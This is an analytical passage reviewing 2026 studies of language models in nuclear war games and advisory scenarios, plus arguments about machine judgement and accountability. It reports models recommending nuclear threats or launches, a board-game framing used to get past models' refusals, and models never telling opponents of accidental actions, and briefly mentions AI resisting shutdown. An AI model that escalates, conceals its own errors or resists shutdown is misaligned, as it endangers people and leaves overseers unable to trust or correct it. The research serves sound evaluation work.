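Two studies from August 2026 cover more models and ask them for recommendations. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. They varied which real country was making the decision, and in some versions they added sentences about a threat to the state's survival. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times.

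In the escalation scenarios a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a much cruder problem. Each advised a country in the last round of a board game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, the enemy could not retaliate, and a launch guaranteed victory. The prompt did not mention civilians and said that the leadership expected to win.

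GPT-5.2 is the only model that took part in all three studies.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country through a long crisis | Reached 450 or above in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a country that loses if it is behind when time runs out | Reached 450 or above in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a real country | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
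| Touchent | Advise the only nuclear power in a board game | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

A newspaper could report GPT-5.2 as peaceful or aggressive depending on which row it chose. The figures are compatible because the tests offered different rewards and counted different things, but none of them measures a general willingness to use nuclear weapons. Touchent's 93 to 100 per cent mainly shows that the model finds the winning move when prompted only to win.

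Wording alone can also change whether a model launches. When Touchent translated the English prompt into Japanese, Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch rate fell from 40 per cent to zero in a game it was already winning. In a separate test on the same game, adding an instruction to the English prompt to reason only in English raised the rate from 40 to 93 per cent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese produced a rate of 37 per cent. Four of the other models launched almost every time in every language.

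Jensen and colleagues found smaller effects when they added two sentences, one about a threat to the state's survival and one mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as an option. Nuclear recommendations, including threats, rose significantly in three of the eight models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model GLM-4.7. The small effect on GPT-5.2 suggests that mentioning a threat to survival was not enough by itself to transform the model's behavior in Payne's games, although the two tests differ in too many ways to be sure.

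The country in the scenario mattered more. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This gap may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias. But a planner who asked a model to play North Korea in an exercise might conclude that the country was far more willing to make nuclear threats than the United States, when some of the difference came from the model's training.

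Models often answered the same question differently. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, a staff officer who asks once will probably not see that recommendation, but if five offices each ask once, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will. Consistent models are not necessarily cautious, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of them.

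### From playing to advising

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that people have misunderstood these games, because war games are meant to study human judgement and a game between models provides data only about models. This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict what a president would do. The objection is weaker for someone who wants to know how a model would behave as an adviser, since that person needs data about models. However, a model may advise differently from how it plays.

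One reason a model's advice may differ between a simulated crisis and a real one is that the model may recognise the simulation as a game. Touchent used a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike. The same model could therefore recommend a launch in the test and refuse to discuss one in a real briefing. A refusal would be a problem if the staff had come to depend on the model for their options.

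Limiting models to a fixed list of answers can hide other advice they would give. Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their questions with "None of the above" added as a choice. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. On arms control they chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time to propose cooperating if certain conditions were met. The original choices allowed only cooperation or refusal, so they made the models look more hostile to arms control than they may have been.

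Panda and Reddie think the models escalate partly because of the text they were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and officials mostly express their doubts in private. This is plausible, but it cannot explain why models presumably trained on many of the same books behave so differently. Payne suspects that a later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers, made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until defeat seemed certain, but he cannot check this from outside OpenAI.

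Forecasting is the part of Payne's study closest to advice, since a leader would ask an adviser what the enemy will do next. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's action 66 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 per cent and Gemini's 51 per cent. This standard is generous, because economic sanctions score 30 and a full-scale conventional assault scores 80, so a model that predicted sanctions when the opponent invaded would still count as correct. The largest errors came at the most dangerous moments, as when Gemini expected conventional war in the turn when GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes. The models were also forecasting other language models, which may be easier or harder to predict than a human leader.

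Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and only the side responsible knew that its action had been unintended. The prompts encouraged the models to consider telling their opponents, but none did. In a real crisis, an adviser with the same habit might not suggest telephoning the other capital to explain a mistake.

No person received the advice in any of the three 2026 studies, so the studies can show what a model recommends but not whether a president or a staff officer would act on it.

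### Singer's objection

P. W. Singer, who writes about technology and war, argues in AI Frontiers that this research focuses on the wrong danger. He thinks political leaders would neither hand a nuclear decision to a machine nor follow its advice against their own judgement. They are too confident in themselves, he says, even to let AI pick a Supreme Court nominee. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

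Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," but that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. He expects them to do more of this as they improve.

A president who has just learned of an attack may not have an opinion yet, and may not know that a model drafted the options. Singer is probably right that a president with a settled opinion would not abandon it because a machine disagreed. But he also warns that leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and that some of the most dangerous proposals of the Cuban Missile Crisis came in its first days. If a staff officer uses a model to draft the first list of options, the model could supply those ideas without anyone deferring to it. The Chinese requests do not rule this out, because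 an officer can use a general-purpose model even if the armed forces never order one for nuclear use.

### Testing a model as a nuclear adviser

A better test would give the model's advice to people and measure how it affected their decisions. Researchers could recruit officers and officials and randomly give each a briefing alone, a briefing with a memo from an experienced human adviser, or a briefing with a memo from the model. Participants would record a first judgement, read the briefing and then decide. If more people chose a nuclear threat after reading the model's memo than after reading the human's, that would be evidence of the model's influence on people, which simulations where the model plays alone cannot provide.

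The researchers should also examine the memo. Before the exercise, a panel of experts could list the reasonable options, including waiting for a second sensor, consulting allies and contacting the enemy privately. The researchers could then count how many of these the model left out. They would need answers from many experts, because Jensen and colleagues warn that experts can disagree sharply about such scenarios. The model's recommendation is not an obvious failure if half the experts would also make it.

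Good advice should change when an important fact changes and stay the same when an unimportant one does. Suppose researchers tell a model that 10 per cent of the country's missiles would survive an attack, and it recommends waiting in 40 runs out of 50. They change the figure to 90 per cent, and it recommends waiting in 41. The survival rate should matter a great deal to the decision, but it apparently had little effect on the model's advice. If the recommendations then change when the researchers reorder the options or translate the prompt, a planner has good reason not to use the model.

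Some of the scenarios should be false alarms. A disguised version of the June 1980 false alarm could include missile counts that differ between command posts, to test whether the model detects the contradiction before it recommends anything. The details would have to be changed enough that the model couldn't recognise the case and infer from the historical outcome that no missiles were coming.

Researchers would have to test the complete system that officers will use, including its instructions, documents and software tools, because Jensen and colleagues expect these to change a model's behaviour. They would also have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model. Payne tested Claude Sonnet 4, Jensen and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5, and Touchent tested Sonnet 4.6, so their results don't show how the next version will answer.

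## Whether reasoning about survival amounts to strategic judgement

Language models write fluently about national survival, as they did in Payne's games. Critics argue that this cannot be judgement, because a machine has nothing to lose in a nuclear war. Whether the critics are right depends on whose survival they mean and on what judgement adds to a good forecast.

### Survival of the state, its forces and the machine

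A state survives an attack if enough of its people, territory and institutions remain for it to carry on, but people can still disagree about whether a state has survived. One of Payne's prompts described an enemy that planned to overthrow the government and execute its leaders. A dictator might call that the end of the state, although most of the population could live through it.

Retaliatory forces matter because they help protect the state, but either can outlast the other. Submarines at sea would survive an attack that killed most of the people at home. A precise conventional attack might destroy missiles in remote silos and leave every city standing. A program survives if it keeps running or someone keeps a copy, and a government could delete it without endangering the country.

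Writers often shift from one meaning of "survival" to another. A planner who says "we won't survive if we wait" may mean only that the missiles in their silos won't, which is a much weaker reason to launch. Ramirez, in a blog post for The Times of Israel, describes a machine that judges escalation by how well it preserves a country's deterrent, then turns to "the shutdown problem". An opinion article in Common Dreams, *No World Leader Wants to Push the Nuclear Button*, warns against AI in nuclear decisions and cites a company prospectus that lists evading shutdown orders among its risks. But a machine that resists shutdown could still give cautious nuclear advice, and one that accepts shutdown could recommend a first strike, so tests of whether models resist shutdown reveal little about how a model would weigh a country's losses.

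A model that reasons about a state's survival is pursuing a goal someone else set. Payne wrote the goals in his games, and a different prompt could have asked the same models to minimize deaths on both sides. Soldiers also pursue goals that others set, but a soldier usually has a home in the country they serve and some opinion about whether the goal is worth a war.

### The argument in four steps

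The case against machine judgement draws on three classic deterrence writers. Bernard Brodie, an early American nuclear strategist, argued in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) that the main purpose of armed forces had changed from winning wars to averting them. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics, argued in 1990 that nuclear weapons protect a state's survival by making everyone cautious, because leaders can see without fine calculation that they could lose their cities. Thomas Schelling argued that a threat deters only if the opponent believes that holding back will avoid the punishment, so both sides need the chance to stop.

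The other main source is *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay. They treat AI as a technology for prediction, which means using available data to fill in missing information. They define judgement as deciding what one values. A program might predict that a strike would destroy 80 per cent of an enemy's missiles and kill two million people. A more accurate prediction would not settle whether anyone should order that strike, because that is a matter of judgement.

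Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Deterrence works through people who fear losing something and can reconsider before they act.
2. Strategic judgement includes deciding which losses matter and how much risk to accept in order to avoid them.
3. A machine can predict outcomes and look for the action that best serves a goal, but it bears no loss if the action goes badly.
4. Therefore a machine's reasoning about survival cannot replace the judgement of the people whose survival is at stake.

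The third premise is also popular outside universities. An opinion article in Stars and Stripes (2025) argues that AI lacks empathy and the "profound sense of responsibility that keeps leaders grounded".

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that only those who bear a loss can decide what avoiding it is worth, which is doubtful. Trustees manage money they will never own, and doctors advise on diseases they don't have. A president in an airborne command post would be safer than a family living near a missile base, yet nobody thinks the family should therefore decide.

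"Cannot replace" is also ambiguous. It might mean that a machine would reason badly about survival, which researchers can test, or that a machine cannot hold the authority to choose, however well it reasons. Critics often give evidence for the first claim but conclude the second.

Goldfarb and Lindsay think military AI works best where the data are good and people already agree on what they want, as in much administrative work. Where the data are poor and the values are in dispute, they leave the decision to people. A nuclear crisis has both problems, so their framework supports leaving the decision to people whether or not machines have feelings. They also argue that better machine prediction makes human judgement more important, because people have more predictions to act on and must still choose among them.

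### Orlando on hesitation and disobedience

Nathan Orlando, who teaches political science at Benedictine College, defends human fallibility in "Salvific User Error: A Classical Take on AI and Nuclear Deterrence". The article appeared in the April-May 2026 issue (68.2) of *Survival*, the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies. The "salvific", or saving, error is a person's failure to do what the system or the rules require.

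According to a summary by RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, Orlando takes from Brodie and Schelling the idea that deterrence needs time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation, all of which depend on people. He thinks doubt, fear and caution keep deterrence stable, even though they look like defects in a system built for speed, and that a purely rational approach would lead to catastrophe.

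Orlando sees the appeal of automation, much as Lowther and McGiffin did when they proposed an American dead hand, and he thinks new weapons could cut decision time to as little as three minutes. He accepts AI for data analysis, intelligence and making systems more reliable, but would not let it decide whether to launch.

His main evidence is the history of false alarms, which supports his argument less well than he suggests. He repeats the unverified figure of 99.9 per cent for the 1960 warning from Greenland. By his account, the radar station traced the signals to the moon before NORAD had informed the president, so nobody had to disobey anything. He also says that Petrov did nothing with the warning he received, and that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have acted on it. There are good reasons to doubt both claims.

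The case for disobedience also depends on where in the chain it happens. Suppose one commander must approve every launch and refuses half the time, whatever the evidence. This would prevent half of all mistaken launches but also half of all justified ones, and an enemy that knew this might risk an attack. Suppose instead that the commander always approves, but each of 50 missile crews refuses half the time. About 25 crews would fire whether the warning was real or false. The enemy could be sure of retaliation, but a false alarm would also be almost certain to start a war.

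Hesitation is a safeguard only if people hesitate more over false warnings than over true ones. Petrov's did help in this way, because he doubted the warning partly because it showed so few missiles, and 500 would presumably have worried him more. A machine could also take the number of missiles into account if its designers had thought of it. Orlando would probably reply that designers can't think of everything. He argues that AI copes badly with departures from standard procedure, citing the CAPTCHA tests that websites use to tell people from programs, and ChatGPT-4's inability to explain its own reasoning. These examples concern older systems, but Scharre's doubt about how AI would cope with a real attack applies to newer ones too.

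### His concession about automatic retaliation

Orlando expects that rival nuclear powers may eventually use AI in launch decisions. He urges international talks on a ban, but thinks nobody could be certain every state was obeying it. He concedes that this uncertainty might strengthen deterrence. An attacker who suspects that retaliation would be automatic, with no human conscience to delay it, has less reason to hope the victim will hold back.

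He compares this to the "madman theory", the idea associated with President Nixon that enemies will back down if they think a leader is capable of anything. However, a supposed madman can still de-escalate once the enemy has complied, whereas a machine might have no way to do so.

The concession seems to conflict with his conclusion that using AI in the launch decision would not make nuclear powers more secure. The two claims are consistent if the deterrent effect comes from a rival's suspicion that AI is involved. A government could then keep people in charge and still benefit from that suspicion, without risking a malfunction. Building the system would add that risk and perhaps frighten the rival only a little more. RTVI reports both claims without connecting them.

 

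Schwartz and Horowitz's survey experiment gives the concession some support, since British MPs were less willing to defy a Russian threat when it was automated. But the threat in that scenario was meant to protect an invasion of Estonia. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that the original Soviet system was essentially defensive, whereas an aggressor could use automation to keep others from helping its victim. If suspected automation makes threats more effective, it helps aggressors as well as defenders.

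Suspicion could also make a crisis more dangerous. A state that believes its rival's missiles will launch on a computer's warning has to fear the rival's false alarms, and might attack the rival's command system to prevent one. Another War on the Rocks article, which applies Schelling's ideas to AI, argues that faster decisions and less human control add chance to a crisis and create new ways for an unintended nuclear war to start. Schelling thought leaders could put pressure on each other by letting the risk of war rise, but this is useful to them only if they can also lower the risk again.

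### Fear can also hasten a launch

The first premise treats fear as a source of caution, but Schelling himself described how fear can cause an attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same.

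Nuclear forces can put governments in this position. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, considers how a state might use conventional weapons to disable a rival's ability to retaliate, and warns that this may encourage pre-emption. The people behind the KGB's search for signs of an American attack were also frightened.

The effect of fear depends partly on what leaders are afraid of losing. Fear for their cities gives them a strong reason to avoid war, while fear for their missiles gives them a reason to fire early, and the same person can feel both at once. Judging by Horowitz's argument about confidence in retaliation, secure submarines probably weaken the fear of losing missiles. The first premise is therefore true mainly of states whose forces could survive an attack and so don't need to be fired early.

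A machine without fear would not panic, but it could still recommend striking first. If its instructions made keeping the missiles a high priority, it could reach that recommendation by calculation, as a calm general might.

### Putting a price on catastrophe

Engineers could try to substitute for fear by giving nuclear war an enormous penalty in a program's objective. The program would then avoid actions that make war more likely, whether or not it feels anything. Ramirez objects that a leader may reject a nuclear strike as morally unthinkable, whereas an optimising system rejects it only if it lowers the score. But engineers could also forbid certain strikes outright, and such a rule might be more reliable than a leader's moral conviction.

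The harder problem is choosing the numbers. Suppose a nuclear strike would save 20,000 of a country's soldiers and kill 100,000 enemy civilians. Let w be the weight the program gives to one enemy civilian's death, where the death of one of its own soldiers counts as 1. Ignoring every other consequence, the program recommends the strike if

20,000 > w × 100,000

which means if w is below 0.2. For a strike that kills two million civilians, w would have to be below 0.01. A program with w set at 0.1 would therefore recommend the first strike and reject the second, while one with w set at 1 would reject both.

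Data on missiles or casualties cannot show what w should be. Surveys could reveal what weight the public seems to use, but a government would still have to decide whether to adopt it. The calculation also leaves out what would happen after the strike, including whether other countries would then use nuclear weapons. Somebody has to decide how far into the future the program should count consequences.

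A program that treats any nuclear use as infinitely bad will never recommend retaliation, and an enemy that learned this would have less to fear. If the penalty for nuclear use is small, the program may recommend launching on weak evidence. Choosing a penalty between these extremes means deciding how much risk of accidental war to accept for a stronger deterrent. This is the judgement in the second premise, and the engineers who set the penalty make it for everyone.

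So this reply refutes the claim that a machine cannot give catastrophe enough weight, but not the second premise, because people still have to decide what counts as a catastrophe and how bad it is.

### A calm adviser to a frightened leader

An adviser does not need to share the leader's fear, and may be more useful without it. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI's most important effect will be to help people think differently about escalation, risk and bargaining. Its author thinks abstract games between models offer limited insight into real crises. The author's research uses more concrete scenarios, including a 2030 conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan, and draws on exercises with human players.

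Claude hinted at such advice in Payne's first-strike game, when it pointed out that the intelligence was only moderately reliable. A frightened president might need to hear this, and it would be odd to reject a true and relevant warning because its source would not die in the war.

However, calm wording can make an estimate seem more certain than it is. The article that Reader Supported News republished describes AI as offering an "illusion of cool exactitude". In it, Jacquelyn Schneider, whose war-game players wanted to automate their launches, worries that leaders will use AI to reduce uncertainty without understanding how uncertain the algorithms are. A model that recommends a nuclear threat in one run and a phone call in the next may sound equally calm both times.

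Critics of machine advice often point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Stars and Stripes credits President Kennedy's restraint, and also his advisers, with preventing nuclear war. Kennedy leaned toward an air strike on the first day and changed his mind over several days of argument. His example shows the value of time and disagreement at least as much as the value of a leader's instincts. A machine might provide some of the disagreement, but it cannot give the president more time if he or she believes that missiles are about to land.

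### The overrides people remember

The best-known stories about nuclear warning are of people who rejected a false alarm, partly because believing one might have started a nuclear war that left few people to tell the story. The record is also small. If officers wrongly believed one serious false alarm in five, they would still have a 41 per cent chance of rejecting four in a row, so the rejection of all four famous alarms is weak evidence that people are reliable.

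Other cases reflect less well on human judgement. Crew members of the *Vincennes* reported a descending fighter, although their combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian-type transponder code. In June 1980, officers kept carrying out alert procedures after they had rejected the warning. Ordinary software also catches errors, but when a program blocks a corrupted message, it usually just adds an entry to a log, and the public rarely hears about it.

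In 1979 and 1980, officers identified false alarms by comparing the warnings with data from other sensors, which a program can also do. Petrov also asked whether five missiles made sense as an attack, which is closer to strategic judgement because it required some idea of what an American president would be trying to achieve. This one case, in which he put the odds at 50–50, is not enough to show that people generally do this better than machines.

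### How the available options changed people's choices

The comparison with human judgement would be easier if people answered questions about nuclear use consistently. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic et al., 2026), published in the Texas National Security Review, tested this with an online survey of 2,957 American adults in September and October 2024.

Participants read about a war in which Iran had attacked the United States. The United States would win a ground war, and most versions gave an expected number of American military deaths, from 100 to 40,000. The alternative was a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to end the war sooner. Both groups chose between the ground war and a strike, which would kill 100,000 civilians in Group A's version and two million in Group B's. Later, both groups chose again, this time from the ground war and both strikes.

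| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice: chose the only strike on offer | 31.6% (100,000 deaths) | 27.6% (2 million deaths) |
| Second choice: chose the strike killing 100,000 | 28.2% | 34.9% |
| Second choice: chose the strike killing 2 million | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Second choice: chose either strike | 32.2% | 40.0% |

Adding the smaller strike raised Group B's support for nuclear use from 27.6 to 40.0 per cent. Slovic and colleagues think the comparison with two million deaths made 100,000 seem acceptable, and one participant described the smaller strike as "kind of like a bargain". But the rise does not necessarily mean that participants were inconsistent. Someone who always preferred the smaller strike to the ground war, and the ground war to the larger strike, would choose the ground war when the larger strike was the only alternative and switch once the smaller strike was added,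 without any change of values.

The difference between the groups' second choices is better evidence of inconsistency. By then both groups had the same three options and differed only in which strike they had seen first. Yet 40.0 per cent of Group B chose a nuclear strike, compared with 32.2 per cent of Group A. With more than a thousand people in each group, this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Seeing the larger strike first apparently made some people more willing to use the smaller one.

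Some people in Group A also changed their minds in ways that the new option cannot easily explain. After the larger strike appeared, 39 moved from the ground war to the smaller strike and 36 moved the other way, although both options had been available from the start. A few may simply have had second thoughts when asked again.

Support also depended on how the scenario presented American deaths. A nuclear strike that saved 8,000 troops won more support when it reduced expected losses from 8,000 to zero than when it reduced them from 20,000 to 12,000. However, participants may have reasonably doubted a strike that still left 12,000 Americans to die.

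People also differed a great deal. Slovic and colleagues asked about eight attitudes that they regard as punitive, such as support for the death penalty. People who held at least five were almost five times as likely to support a strike as people who held one or none. At first, 43.5 per cent of Republicans and 20.6 per cent of Democrats chose the smaller strike, but the figures were almost identical among the most punitive members of each party. Human judgement about nuclear use may therefore depend heavily on who is president.

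The participants were members of the public answering an online survey for a small payment, so the study gives no direct evidence about how a president would choose. Officials with advisers and experience might be steadier. The study still weakens any argument that assumes human judgement is a fixed standard for machines to meet. It also suggests that software could influence a president simply through which strikes it shows and in what order. Slovic and colleagues recommend that every list of nuclear options include a real non-nuclear one, and that the procedure require time for dissent.

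### Who can answer for the choice

The claim that machines cannot reason well about survival is too general. Testers may be able to show that a particular model reasons badly, but a later model may do better, and the people it is compared with are also inconsistent. Lacking fear does not necessarily make a machine's judgement worse, since fear can cause a mistaken launch as well as prevent one.

The claim about authority is stronger because it would hold even if a machine predicted perfectly. A leader who orders a nuclear strike can be asked to justify it, lose office or face trial, and citizens can choose someone with different values next time. A program can print reasons, and engineers can correct it or turn it off, but none of this makes the program accountable for the deaths. General Cotton told the Senate that AI would remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in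 humans", according to the Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*.

Accountability for a nuclear decision is mainly useful before a war, since there may be no courts or elections afterwards. A president who expects to be held responsible for the decision has a reason to ask in peacetime how the warning system fails and which options the staff have left out. Common Dreams suggests that leaders might welcome AI as a way to escape the judgement of history. A leader who could blame the machine would have less reason to ask those questions.

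Accountability doesn't require one person to decide alone. Slovic and colleagues would spread the authority to order nuclear use among several people, because a single leader may be frightened or vengeful. The others could then object, but this would take time and could make it less clear who was responsible.

The claim about authority also does not rule out every automatic system. AI Frontiers argues that nuclear use will always be a political decision. In one sense this is true even of a dead hand, because a person has to build it and switch it on. That person is responsible for what it does. But switching it on means choosing to launch in circumstances nobody has yet seen, and perhaps giving up the chance to reconsider.

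British prime ministers already make part of this choice in advance. Each writes a secret letter telling the commanders of the country's missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A commander would open it only after deterrence had failed, when retaliation could no longer prevent that attack. A machine might estimate how many people a retaliatory strike would kill and whether it would stop further attacks. The prime minister would still be responsible for ordering the strike, and the commander for carrying it out.
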